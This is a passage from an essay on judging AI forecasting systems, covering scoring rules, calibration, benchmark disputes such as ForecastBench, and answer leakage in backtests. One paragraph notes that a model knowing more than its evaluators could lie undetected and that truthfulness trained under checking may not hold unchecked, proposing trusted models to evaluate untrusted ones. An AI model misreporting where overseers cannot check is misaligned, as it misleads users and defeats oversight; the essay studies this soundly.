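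The obvious remedy, sharing the files and looking only at meetings that belong to both classes, can leave too few meetings for a reliable frequency. Suppose there are five. The two original frequencies don't determine how many of those five ended in a cut, which could be anything from none to all five. If three did, the frequency is 60%, but one more cut would have made it 80%. Adding further facts about June, such as a new governor or an election, shrinks the class until only the June meeting is left. The frequency in that class is 0% or 100%, and nobody knows which until the vote.

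This is called the reference-class problem. Broad classes are no safer, because some are absurd. Alan Hájek notes that he belongs to a class with the Eiffel Tower, a sandcastle and Mount Everest, and that half of its members are under seven feet tall. Switching from frequencies to evidence does not help much. Hájek (2023), in *Notes to Interpretations of Probability*, observes that the right class seems to depend on all the relevant evidence, and that it is unclear how to identify that evidence without already appealing to probabilities.

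Prompts for language models tend to leave the choice of reference class unstated. For example, one prompt in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) requires the model to give a probability "UNDER ALL CIRCUMSTANCES" and to "pick the base rate" if it can't answer, but doesn't specify which class of events the base rate should come from.

### Comparison with the evaluators' estimate

Evans and colleagues don't choose among these readings. Their evaluators make their own best estimate of the probability and compare the model's number with it. To decide whether a bad number was negligent, the evaluators also need to know how well an AI system could have done. One benchmark they suggest is a set of AI systems trained to approximate the evaluators' accuracy scores. A statement would be negligent if both the evaluators and these systems scored it below some threshold.

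Under an exception for probabilities, a number that lies between the evaluators' estimate and the benchmark's is not negligent, because it is closer to the evaluators' estimate than the benchmark's is. If the evaluators' estimate is 75% and the benchmark's is 55%, the exception covers 60% and 70% but not 40% or 90%. Whether 40% or 90% is negligent still depends on the threshold.

Evans and colleagues would let evaluators use information that emerges after the statement. This is sensible for most facts but awkward for forecasts, because by July the evaluators' estimate of the chance of a June cut is 0% or 100%. The exception would cover everything from 55% to 100% after a cut, and everything from 0% to 55% after a decision to hold. A model that wrote 70% in May would therefore fall under the exception only if the vote was for a cut. For forecasts, the evaluators' estimate should use only what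 people could have known in May, as the test for negligence already does.

Evans and colleagues also distinguish probabilistic claims from unconfident ones. In their example of a claim that is both probabilistic and confident, a speaker who has considered all the relevant evidence finds God "exactly 72% likely to exist". The speaker implies that new evidence would hardly change the number, so the listener has little reason to consult anyone else. An unconfident claim, such as "Perhaps 70%, but I haven't seen the wage figures", encourages the listener to consult other sources. Expressing less confidence always makes a claim less likely to be judged negligent.

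A single percentage can't convey both a probability and how confident someone is in it. Someone might say 50% for a fair coin and 50% for a decision by a central bank she has never heard of, but only the second estimate would change after an hour's reading. A second prompt in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* therefore asks for a probability and, separately, for the model's confidence in it on a scale from 0 to 1. This confidence score also needs a truth condition. One could read it as a claim about how far the probability would move after more research, and test that claim by doing the research.

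The comparison works badly when the model knows more than its evaluators. For example, a model might find a pattern in committee members' speeches that no human reader has noticed, and put the probability of a cut at 95% when the evaluators say 75%. Penalising the model would lose users the better forecast, but accepting whatever the evaluators can't check would let it lie freely. Evans and colleagues thought in 2021 that this was not yet a problem because groups of experts could outperform AI on almost any question, which is much less safe to assume now. They suggest using trusted AI systems to evaluate untrusted ones, or checking how developers trained a system instead of checking its statements. They consider it very unclear whether a model trained to be truthful where people can check it would stay truthful where they can't.

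Forecasts have an advantage over claims about, say, minimum wages, because the evaluators' estimates can be checked against outcomes. If the model gives 95% to 200 events that the evaluators put at 75%, and about 190 of them happen, the evaluators' estimates were worse than the model's. But this check takes many questions, and in the meantime the rule rewards a model for guessing what the evaluators think.

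### "Likely", "unlikely" and "may"

Chatbots often use words where a forecaster would use a number. "The bank may cut" fits nearly any probability above zero, so it claims almost nothing. "Likely" rules out low probabilities, but people disagree about the lowest probability it covers. They disagree even more about "possible", which some people in studies take to mean close to 0% and others close to 50%.

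Evans and colleagues have a rule for ambiguous statements that could apply here. Evaluators would score each interpretation, weight each score by how likely a listener is to adopt that interpretation, and add up the results. If half the users understand "possible" as 5% and half as 50%, and the evaluators' estimate is 50%, the statement is accurate for only half of them. Under this rule, the word's meaning depends on how the audience understands it, not on how the model would define it if asked. That seems right, since the homeowner acts on what she understood.

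It also matters whether models and people attach the same numbers to words. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) asked 19 models to put a number from 0 to 100 on each of 11 expressions, ten times per expression, and compared the answers with averages from 20 older studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people and gave similar numbers for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They tended to give the other expressions higher numbers than people did. For example, "possible" averaged about 51, against 37 for people. The gap looked about two points larger for negative words such as "unlikely" than for positive ones, though the paper calls that difference only suggestive. If a medical chatbot describes side effects as "unlikely", a patient may therefore assume a lower probability than the one the chatbot attaches to the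 word.

That inference assumes a model chooses words by the same scale it uses to define them. To test this, Petridis and colleagues gave each model a number, asked for a matching word, and then asked in a separate query what number the word stood for. On average, GPT-5.5's answer was within 4.5 points of the original number, Claude Opus 4.5's within 6.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5's within 15. Four smaller models missed by more than 25 points, which is the average error from answering 50 every time. So the larger models are fairly consistent when translating isolated words, but the experiment involved no forecasting.

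Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, estimated the probability that a model's hedges express from how often the hedged answers were correct. Roughly, if a model is right 90% of the time when it writes "probably", its "probably" means about 0.9, whatever people mean by the word. They compared these values with human ratings of 115 expressions and found substantial differences. For example, "possible" often signalled much less uncertainty from a model than from a person. The human ratings still separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and test, with the exception of GPT-4o on school mathematics. The models compared, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1, are now old, and the questions had known answers, so the values may not apply to forecasts.

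A model's hedges may also depend on things other than its uncertainty. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) found that, across 30 models and 10 tasks, the confidence of a model's wording agreed only weakly, answer by answer, with the model's internal signals of confidence. Adding cues about attitude to the prompt made the wording more confident but didn't improve the agreement. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that expressed confidence may reflect a learned communication style. Asking for numbers doesn't remove the problem. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites an earlier study in which models' stated confidence averaged 94% regardless of how good their explanations were.

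### Accuracy in place of truth

People who run forecasting tournaments mostly ask how accurate "70%" is, not whether it is true. The philosopher James Joyce, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, treats a rational person as estimating truth values, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and trying to get close. If the bank cuts rates, an 80% forecast of a cut was more accurate than a 60% one, and if it holds, the 60% forecast was more accurate. Evaluators can make this comparison without deciding whether the forecasters meant chances, evidence or their own confidence. They also don't need their own estimate, so they can eventually recognise a model that forecasts better than they do.

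A single outcome can't show whether an individual probability claim was reasonable. If a cut happens, a forecast of 80% taken from a horoscope scores better than a forecast of 60% based on a careful study of the records. We have to assess many forecasts together to reduce the role of luck. Ramsey suggested something similar for beliefs. He considered a person who sees that a toadstool is yellow and concludes that it is unwholesome. He thought this person's confidence should generally match the proportion of yellow toadstools that really are unwholesome. He was judging the person's habit of drawing this conclusion, not their opinion about one toadstool. Similarly, we can ask how often cuts follow when a model writes 70% in circumstances like those in May.

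But somebody has to decide which circumstances are like those in May, so the reference-class problem comes back in the choice of test questions. A model could have an excellent record on a thousand questions about sport and elections and a poor one on interest rates. The homeowner who wants to know about June would have to decide which part of that record applies to her question, and that part may contain only a handful of forecasts.

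## Scoring forecasts once the outcomes are known

By July the bank has voted, and an evaluator can compare a model's probabilities with the outcomes. She needs a scoring rule to turn that comparison into a grade. If the rule is badly chosen, a forecaster will get a better expected score by stating a probability other than the one they believe.

### Scores that reward honesty

The most obvious scoring rule gives forecasters a reason to exaggerate. Under this rule, the loss is the distance between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a cut as 1 and no cut as 0. Suppose a forecaster thinks a cut is 70% likely. If she reports 70%, her loss is 0.3 after a cut and 0.7 otherwise, so her expected loss is 0.42. If she reports 100%, her loss is 0 after a cut and 1 otherwise, so her expected loss is 0.30.

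The Brier score fixes this by squaring the distance. For a stated probability p and an outcome y (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't) the score is (p − y)², and evaluators average it over all the questions. Lower is better, and someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. If the event's probability is q, the expected score for a forecast of p is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

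The forecaster controls only (p − q)², which is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise. She therefore does best on average by stating q, and statisticians call a score with this property proper. The rest of the expected score, q(1 − q), comes from the uncertainty of the event. For a 70% chance it is 0.21, even if the forecaster is flawless. The algebra is the same whether q is the forecaster's own confidence or an objective chance.

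The logarithmic score is y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p), which is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Higher is better, and zero is perfect. Like the Brier score, it is proper, but it penalizes extreme forecasts much more heavily when they are wrong. If an event happens after one forecaster gave it 1% and another gave it 0.1%, their Brier scores are 0.980 and 0.998. Their logarithmic scores (with natural logarithms) are −4.6 and −6.9, and a forecaster who said 0% would score minus infinity. An insurer would probably prefer the logarithmic score, since underestimating the probability of a rare flood by a factor of ten could ruin the business.

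Severe penalties for confident errors can distort forecasts when officials resolve questions wrongly. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) shows that with a steady rate of wrong resolutions, forecasters can score better by avoiding extreme probabilities. If 2% of answers are reversed, an event with a 99% chance will be marked "yes" only about 97% of the time, so a forecast of 97% gets the best expected score.

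Some papers instead report accuracy, the share of questions on which the forecaster gave the actual outcome a probability above 50%. Accuracy treats 51% and 99% alike, so it gives forecasters no reason to state honest probabilities. Average Brier scores can also mislead when a question set mixes different kinds of questions. Paleka and colleagues imagine 50 coin-flip questions and 50 about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts the rare events perfectly but knows nothing about the coin flips averages 0.125. A forecaster who gives every rare event 5% but improves the coin-flip score from 0.25 to 0.15 averages about 0.10 and looks clearly better.

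### Calibration without knowledge

Both kinds of score combine two abilities, calibration and discrimination. Allan Murphy separated them in the Brier score by grouping forecasts by their stated probability. The average Brier score equals the calibration error, minus the discrimination, plus a term that depends only on how common the events were. Calibration error is the average squared gap between the stated probability and how often the events in that group happened. Discrimination is the average squared gap between each group's frequency and the overall frequency.

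The three hypothetical forecasters below predict the outcomes of the same 100 central bank meetings, 60 of which ended in a rate cut. The last two divide the meetings into the same two groups of 50, one with 45 cuts and the other with 15.

| Forecaster | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says 60% every time | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Says 90% for one half, 30% for the other | 0 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
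| Says 80% for one half, 40% for the other | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.16 |

The forecaster who always states the base rate of 60% is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts can't help anyone tell which meetings will end in a cut, and reading her 60% as a different number wouldn't change that. The forecaster who says 80% and 40% is slightly miscalibrated but far more useful, and an evaluator could correct her forecasts by reading 80% as 90% and 40% as 30%. Developers make this sort of statistical correction in practice, and Metaculus's review *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that one improved the Brier scores of forecasting bots by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions.

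Paleka and colleagues give a clearer example, a conclave of 100 cardinals with one question for each. A forecaster who gives every cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated. A second forecaster gives 10% to each of five favourites, including the eventual pope, and 0.5% to each of the others. Her calibration is worse because one in five of her 10% forecasts came true, but her forecast is obviously more useful. She also has the lower, and therefore better, Brier score, at about 0.0085 against 0.0099, which is a reason to check a proper score as well as a calibration chart.

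Discrimination usually declines as the event gets further off. According to the Hindustan Times, Barbara Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters, people selected for their unusual accuracy in forecasting tournaments, could predict events 300 days ahead as well as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead.

### How many questions a verdict needs

Suppose that the right probability is 70% on every question, and that one forecaster always says 70% and another always says 60%. From the formula above, their expected Brier scores are 0.21 and 0.22. This gap of 0.01 is small compared with the effect of luck on any one question. When the event happens, the first forecaster's score is better by 0.07 (0.09 against 0.16), and when it doesn't, her score is worse by 0.13 (0.49 against 0.36).

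Her advantage on each question is therefore one of two values 0.20 apart, so its standard deviation is 0.20 × √(0.7 × 0.3), or about 0.092. Over n independent questions, the standard error of the average advantage is 0.092/√n. The expected gap of 0.01 equals two standard errors, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously, when n is about 340. Even with 340 questions, the observed gap will fall short of the threshold about half the time. An evaluator who wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference needs about 680 questions.

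The worse forecaster scores better about 35% of the time on ten questions and about 12% of the time on a hundred. A forecaster who always said 50% would fall two standard errors behind after about 84 questions instead of 340, because doubling the error divides the number of questions needed by four. But the differences between good forecasters tend to be small, and a bank that votes on its rate eight times a year takes more than 40 years to produce 340 votes.

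### Questions that share a cause

An evaluator in a hurry could pool a dozen central banks. But a single jump in the oil price can surprise all of them in the same month, and then a forecaster who misjudged oil is wrong twelve times for one reason. If the forecasters' score differences on any two questions have a correlation of ρ, then n questions carry only as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

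independent ones. With 340 questions and a correlation of just 0.05, that comes to 19. Adding more questions of the same kind hardly helps, since the number can never exceed 1/ρ, which here is 20.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers predictions that 169 superforecasters and subject experts made in 2022. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved, and the two groups were about equally accurate overall. But on the advances in AI that occurred, the superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% and the experts 24.6%, according to the Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*. Scott Alexander writes on his blog Astral Codex Ten that top human and AI forecasters underestimate AI every year. For example, in the summer of 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem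 (one of a few famous open problems in mathematics) that year.

How much these misses count against the forecasters depends on how correlated the outcomes were. Imagine a forecaster who gives 10% to each of 20 AI milestones, all of which then happen. If the milestones were independent, her probabilities were certainly too low. But if all 20 depend on whether AI progress is fast, and she thought fast progress 10% likely, then a perfectly calibrated forecaster would see this result one time in ten. Some of the specialists Alexander spoke to roughly agree with this second explanation, and treat the misses of 2022 to 2026 as one big correlated failure. Others suspect that the forecasting method is at fault. Good forecasters usually start from historical frequencies and adjust a little, and that may work less well for AI than reasoning from first principles or trends.

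A single shared failure explains well why one batch of forecasts, like those of 2022, went wrong together. It explains the same error year after year less well, because forecasters in 2025 had seen the earlier misses and could have adjusted for them. But a run of bad years is at most a handful of trials, however many questions each year contained, so it is some evidence of a faulty method, but much less than the number of missed questions would suggest.

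### ForecastBench

The best-known attempt to compare models with superforecasters is ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *ForecastBench*, describe a test that uses only questions nobody can answer yet, so that no model can have seen the outcomes. New questions go out every two weeks, and they come in two kinds:

- Market questions come from prediction platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus, and cover things like elections and wars.
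- Dataset questions come from templates that a program fills in from regularly updated data, for example whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10%. Forecasters answer for several dates, from a week to ten years ahead.

The overall score gives equal weight to the averages for each kind.

The human baseline dates from July 2024. Over nine days, 39 superforecasters each answered 20 questions from a set of 200, and about halfway through the organisers let them compare and discuss their forecasts. The median superforecaster answer had a Brier score of 0.096. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.122, almost the same as the median of 500 members of the public (0.121).

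Models tested later have answered entirely different questions, so their raw scores can't be compared with earlier ones. A model might do well in 2026 because the questions were easy. ForecastBench therefore adjusts for difficulty. For market questions, its main leaderboard takes the forecaster's Brier score and subtracts the Brier score of the market price on the day forecasts were due. If the price was 80% and the event happened, the market scores 0.04, so a forecaster who said 90% and scored 0.01 gets −0.03. Dataset questions have no price, so their adjustment relies on how well models did on the same questions.

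At the start of 2026 superforecasters still led by 0.017. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, equated that gap with about a year of progress and projected parity for November 2026, with an interval from January 2026 to November 2027. In July, a few months before the projected date, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* listed several systems that were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The highest-ranked system came from Cassi AI. It searches for news, combines forecasts from several language models and has another model review the reasoning. On market questions it ranked above the superforecasters, which no AI system had done before.

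The evidence for parity is a set of one-sided p-values: 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for two systems from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. A p-value of 0.41 means that if Cassi and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction 41% of the time. Failing to find a difference doesn't establish parity, because a small enough test would fail to distinguish almost anybody from a superforecaster. Here the humans' market score, half their total, rests on 57 resolved questions, far below the 340 needed in the example above. The Institute itself says the intervals overlap substantially and fit parity better than an AI lead.

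### The dispute over parity

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* appeared about a week later. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it loses business if a cheap program is just as good. Its main objection is that the models keep improving while the human forecasts they are compared with date from 2024. The Institute concedes that the extrapolation becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment also says that the superforecasters worked largely alone. This is hard to reconcile with the group stage that Karger and colleagues describe, although the superforecasters did lack the chance they normally have to update their forecasts afterwards.

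The deeper problem with an old baseline is that the difficulty adjustment uses market prices as a ruler, and the ruler may have changed length. If the markets of 2026 are sharper than those of 2024, a model that beats them by 0.02 has done something harder than the superforecasters did. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that AI traders are flooding into these markets, which could well have sharpened them. So the frozen baseline might flatter the humans, and nobody can tell from the adjusted scores. Another feature of the design favours the humans more plainly. As a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* pointed out, it sets a single model against the median of a crowd, and a crowd's median usually beats most of its members. (This is less of a handicap for Cassi, which averages over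 several models itself.)

Good Judgment also objects to the questions. The Institute values market questions because they often require judgement about novel events, but its examples included whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July would be the warmest on record. Good Judgment thinks, reasonably, that a sports database or climate records would give a model much of what it needs to answer those.

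A second company post, Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, quotes a superforecaster who worried that "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance." *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) tested this worry on market questions by comparing each entry with the market price. (Dominus is a pseudonym, so readers can't check whether the author has a stake in the result.) By 11 August, 527 entries had enough resolved questions. After correction for the number of tests, 442 were significantly worse than the price and none was significantly better.

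Cassi and the superforecasters' median came close. Cassi beat the market's Brier score by 0.0220 (95% interval 0.0055 to 0.0403), and the superforecasters beat it by 0.0173 (0.0016 to 0.0354). Cassi's lead over the superforecasters is small compared with the uncertainty in either figure. Dominus argues that these two should be tested without the correction because other people had already singled them out. That is fair for the superforecasters, whose forecasts date from 2024, but less convincing for Cassi, which the Institute singled out because it was at the top of this leaderboard.

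Luck seems a worse explanation for the results on dataset questions, where 17 entries ranked above superforecasters on the Institute's preliminary leaderboard in July. Those entries aren't all independent, though, since the top three came from one company, Torchcast.

### Forecasts that copy the market

The remaining objection is that models may copy the market price. ForecastBench gives forecasters the price from ten days before their answers are due. Good Judgment cites an earlier finding by the Institute that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had seen. A model could get that correlation by repeating each price with small changes. Cassi's software openly compares its forecasts with the market price. When the two differ a lot, a language model reviews the forecast and may adjust it. Bastani and colleagues report that this step improved an earlier version's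 Brier score by almost 0.01.

The simplest reply is that the human forecasters saw the market prices too. Dominus quotes one superforecaster who wrote that the market price of 36% seemed about right. Paleka and colleagues propose giving everyone the price and grading only the improvement on it. The difficulty adjustment for market questions comes close to doing this.

ForecastBench now publishes a Brier Index, (1 − √B) × 100, where B is the adjusted Brier score moved back to a positive scale. Answering 50% to everything gives 50, and perfect foresight gives 100. Dominus calculated that copying the market price exactly as shown would score 70.9, and copying the fresher price from the due date would score 72.3. Cassi scored 76.6 and the superforecasters 75.6, so copying the listed market can't explain either result, though a system might still benefit from better prices elsewhere. Three-quarters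 of the entries on the leaderboard scored no higher than someone who copied the price shown.

For anyone with a question that no market covers, the more telling result comes from ForecastBench's own simple models, which answered the same questions with and without the price. They typically scored 68.1 with it and 51.5 without, hardly better than always saying 50%. These models lack the search tools that the leading systems have, so 51.5 is no estimate of what Cassi would score alone. But a good score on questions that came with a price is weak evidence about questions that don't. (Scores on the Index from different dates aren't comparable either. The superforecasters' figure fell from 80.3 to 75.6 between April and August 2026, although not one of their forecasts had changed, because the conversion depends on how hard the whole pool of questions is.)

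Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times test on the US Federal Reserve's rate decisions since November 2024, run on past meetings with precautions against leakage. The AI system did about as well as the market and, according to its written reasoning, relied heavily on market trackers. Good Judgment says its own superforecasters beat the market, for instance by staying at 100% for a cut in September 2025 when the market was in the low 90s. The difference in Brier score for that decision is less than 0.01. The Fed holds eight scheduled meetings a year, so the test covers fewer than twenty decisions, many of which had the same causes.

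### Contests against current forecasters

Metaculus, which runs a rival benchmark, avoids the frozen baseline by having its Pros, a paid team of leading human forecasters, answer the same questions as bots in the same season. It compares the teams on a scale based on the logarithmic score, where zero is a tie. In the second quarter of 2025, the bot team trailed by 20 points per question. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* reports that it trailed by 1.25 points in the first months of 2026, with a 95% interval from 4.87 behind to 2.37 ahead. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a gap of 0.26 points for that summer, with a p-value of 0.935.

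The Pros were therefore still ahead when Wilson published in December 2026, but the gap could easily be due to chance. Four of the ten Pros beat every individual bot. This comparison seems to be better evidence of near-parity than ForecastBench, because both sides answered the same questions at the same time. It also supersedes Good Judgment's remark in July that Metaculus's Pros had led in every competition "by a large margin".

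An AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time on 5 September 2026, and other AIs took second and fifth place, the Hindustan Times reports. The Cup is a seasonal forecasting contest open to people and programs. Hundreds of entrants answered questions about topics such as the price of oil and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winning bot, said he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. It beat four start-ups that had more than $15 million in funding between them.

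The human entrants aren't necessarily the world's best, and the Cup only tests forecasts about four months ahead. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, calls recent tournament successes "more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head competitions". The writer has a reason to promote these successes, so the criticism deserves some weight.

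The Forecasting Research Institute promised a new round with superforecasters in autumn 2026 to replace the 2024 baseline. As of early December, no results appear to be public. Good Judgment has already said that another single round would only produce another baseline that goes out of date. It would prefer a continuing contest in which forecasters can update their forecasts and decision makers choose the topics.

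### Gambling for first place

Under a proper scoring rule, honest forecasts get the best expected score, but they don't necessarily give the best chance of coming first. For example, a contest might have 200 questions about mortgage rates, house prices and bank shares, all of which depend on a central bank's June vote on interest rates. Each question has an 80% chance of resolving as yes if the bank cuts rates and a 20% chance if it doesn't, and the questions are otherwise independent. The chance of a cut is 70%, so the honest forecast for each question is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 62%. A gambler instead forecasts 80% on every question, as if the cut were certain.

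| Average Brier score | Honest (62%) | Gambler (80%) |
|---|---|---|
| If the bank cuts | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| If it doesn't | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| Expected | 0.24 | 0.27 |

The gambler has a worse expected score than an honest rival but almost always beats that rival when the bank cuts, which happens about 70% of the time. Against twenty equally honest forecasters, who would each otherwise have about a 5% chance of winning, gambling looks very attractive. Even betting on no cut would improve a forecaster's chance of winning. Someone who said 20% throughout would win about 30% of the time, and wouldn't have to share the victory with those who gambled on a cut.

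Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who said he had tried "to maximize my probability of winning" rather than the accuracy of each answer. They find it unclear whether current language models gamble in this way, because the models aren't consistent enough from one question to the next. But a system can win through overconfidence without anyone intending it. If developers enter dozens of systems with different biases, one that happens to be overconfident about an event will top the table when that event occurs. Users will then pick it for its rank and find that it does worse the next time.

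The same caution applies to trading profits. According to the Hindustan Times, a developer at Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, the sixth-best return in its history. Someone who staked everything on each bet at even odds would need 16 wins in a row to do that, and about one gambler in 65,000 would manage it by luck. The developer may be very good, but we can't tell from this return alone, because the best returns among millions of users would look spectacular even if nobody had any skill.

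Testing a forecaster over several separate periods makes gambling less likely to succeed, because a gambler has to be lucky in each one. Paying forecasters for points instead of rank also helps. The human entrants in the Metaculus Cup shared $5,000 in proportion to their points, which removes much of the financial reason to gamble, though an entrant might still gamble for the publicity of winning.

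### One forecast from a good forecaster

Suppose a model has scored well on thousands of questions over several years, and it now gives a 70% chance of a June rate cut. The homeowner has good reason to prefer that number to her own guess, provided her question resembles the ones in the test. But she can't tell from the score how far off this particular number is.

One reason is that errors on different topics can cancel out. Suppose a model gives a 70% probability to each of 100 sporting events and 100 interest rate cuts, and 80 of the sporting events and 60 of the rate cuts happen. Its 70% forecasts look perfectly calibrated, because 140 of the 200 events happened. But if those frequencies are typical, its forecasts are ten points too low for sport and ten points too high for rate cuts. Scoring each topic separately would reveal this, but it raises the reference-class problem again.

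The other reason comes from the formula for the expected score, which adds the forecaster's error, (p − q)², to the uncertainty of the events, q(1 − q). An average score of 0.10 calculated from the outcomes doesn't separate the two. A flawless forecaster would score about 0.10 on events that each had an 89% chance. A forecaster who gave a 68% chance to events that were certain to happen would score about the same, although only this second forecaster could have given the homeowner a better forecast.

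## Testing forecasts without waiting for the outcomes

A developer who changes a forecasting model's instructions in May can't tell from the June vote alone whether the change helped, and waiting for hundreds of votes would take decades. She may not live to see the answer to a question about 2070, and nobody can observe what a rate cut in March would have done to unemployment. Evaluators have therefore looked for tests that don't require new outcomes. They ask models about events that have already happened, check whether a model's forecasts are consistent with each other, or compare them with other forecasters' predictions.

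### Asking about the past

In pastcasting, an evaluator asks about events whose outcomes she already knows, so she can score the model's answers immediately. She tries to keep everything written after a chosen date away from the model. In December 2026, for example, she might ask for the probability, as of 1 May 2025, that the bank would cut its rate in June 2025.

She wants the score to show how well the model would have forecast in May 2025. This counterfactual claim is often odd, because many models tested this way didn't exist then. It means that a system with this model's abilities, but only the information available in May 2025, would have given about the same number. The claim fails if the model had access to the outcome, a problem known as leakage.

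Answers can leak through the documents a model reads during the test or through the text it was trained on. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) calls the first feature leakage and the second parametric leakage. Paleka and colleagues add that the choice of questions can reveal answers even if the model has seen nothing it shouldn't have.

Their example is a question from 2021, whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. She died in 2022, so in 2025 it looks like a good question for pastcasting. But she would have turned 100 in 2026. A model that knows the test is taking place in 2025 can work out that the answer is no, since nobody could have confirmed a yes by then. (This clue disappeared in April 2026, because after her hundredth birthday the evaluator could have confirmed either answer.)

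Published tests contain the same flaw. One set of questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024 included "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?", which could have resolved that early only if the answer was yes. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in that set had resolved early in this way, and that at least 10% of another set was trivial to forecast for anyone who knew when the questions had resolved. They recommend keeping only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test.

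Writing questions afterwards from news articles creates a different problem, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. One set of questions written this way included whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of the set is similarly specific, though they call this judgement subjective. Even weak classifiers got more than 80% of the set's yes-or-no questions right by exploiting shortcuts.

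If the model can search the web, the evaluator has to rely on the search engine's date filter, which can let later information through. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, which won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 2024, and limited the results to January–September of that year. One result was dated 14 January but highlighted the prize. Search results can leak information even when the pages are correctly dated. A search for "wuhan" limited to before December 2018 prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became famous only after the pandemic began. The search engine had probably ranked old pages by what later turned out to be important. Filtering out pages that reveal the outcome doesn't fully solve the problem. A page updated after the event may originally have suggested the wrong outcome, and removing it spares the model a mistake it would have made at the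 time.

Developers publish a cutoff date for each model's training text, but it is only a rough guide. A version of GPT-4o from August 2024 gave its cutoff as October 2023 and responded that it had no information about anything later. When Paleka and colleagues changed its instructions to give the cutoff as November 2023, it described a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on 15 November. This doesn't prove leakage, since the press had discussed a visit in October and the date may have been a guess. A model's release date is a safer limit, but using it leaves fewer questions to test on.

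### Measuring what a model remembers

The standard check for parametric leakage compares a model's scores on events before and after its cutoff. If the model does much better on the earlier events, the evaluator suspects it memorized the outcomes. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) shows that this check can fail badly. Zhang and Stadie scored five leading models only on ForecastBench questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so no outcome could have been in the training text. They then compared the earlier half of the questions with the later half. Four of the five models did significantly better on the earlier half, by up to 0.061 in Brier score relative to human crowds, so the standard check would have wrongly flagged all four for leakage.

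The likely reason is that models legitimately know more about the world shortly before their cutoff, and this knowledge goes stale. Zhang and Stadie prove that a larger test wouldn't separate the effect of this knowledge from the effect of memorized outcomes. If we see only forecasts and outcomes, any mixture of the two explains the good scores before the cutoff equally well. Equal scores before and after the cutoff also don't show that a test is free of memorized outcomes.

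They also work out how much a partial memory is worth. Suppose that memory pulls a forecast part of the way from the honest probability h towards the outcome y, so that the model states

p = (1 − w)h + wy

where w runs from 0 (no memory) to 1 (perfect memory). The Brier score then falls from (h − y)² to (1 − w)²(h − y)². If the honest forecast was 40% and the bank cut, a pull of w = 0.5 raises the forecast to 70% and improves the score from 0.36 to 0.09. Half the pull brings three-quarters of the benefit, and w = 0.3 already brings 51%. A vague recollection is therefore almost as damaging to the test as a clear one. The benefit is also largest where the honest forecast was far from the outcome, so leakage helps weak forecasters most on the questions that should expose them.

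To test their methods, Zhang and Stadie planted leakage in training data. They trained two copies of an open Qwen model, each on 95 million tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one), including news-style documents about 988 forecasting questions. The documents stated the outcomes for the first copy and omitted them for the second. The number of documents that revealed an outcome varied at random from 0 to 64 per question. With none, the copies did equally well. One document improved the first copy's Brier score by about 0.01, sixteen by about 0.04, and sixty-four by 0.063. With sixty-four, the gain was 0.010 on the easiest fifth of the questions and 0.128 on the hardest fifth. The formula predicted an even larger gain on the hardest questions, so it seems to give an upper limit there. These results come from extra training on one model, and outcomes in ordinary training data may have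 smaller or larger effects.

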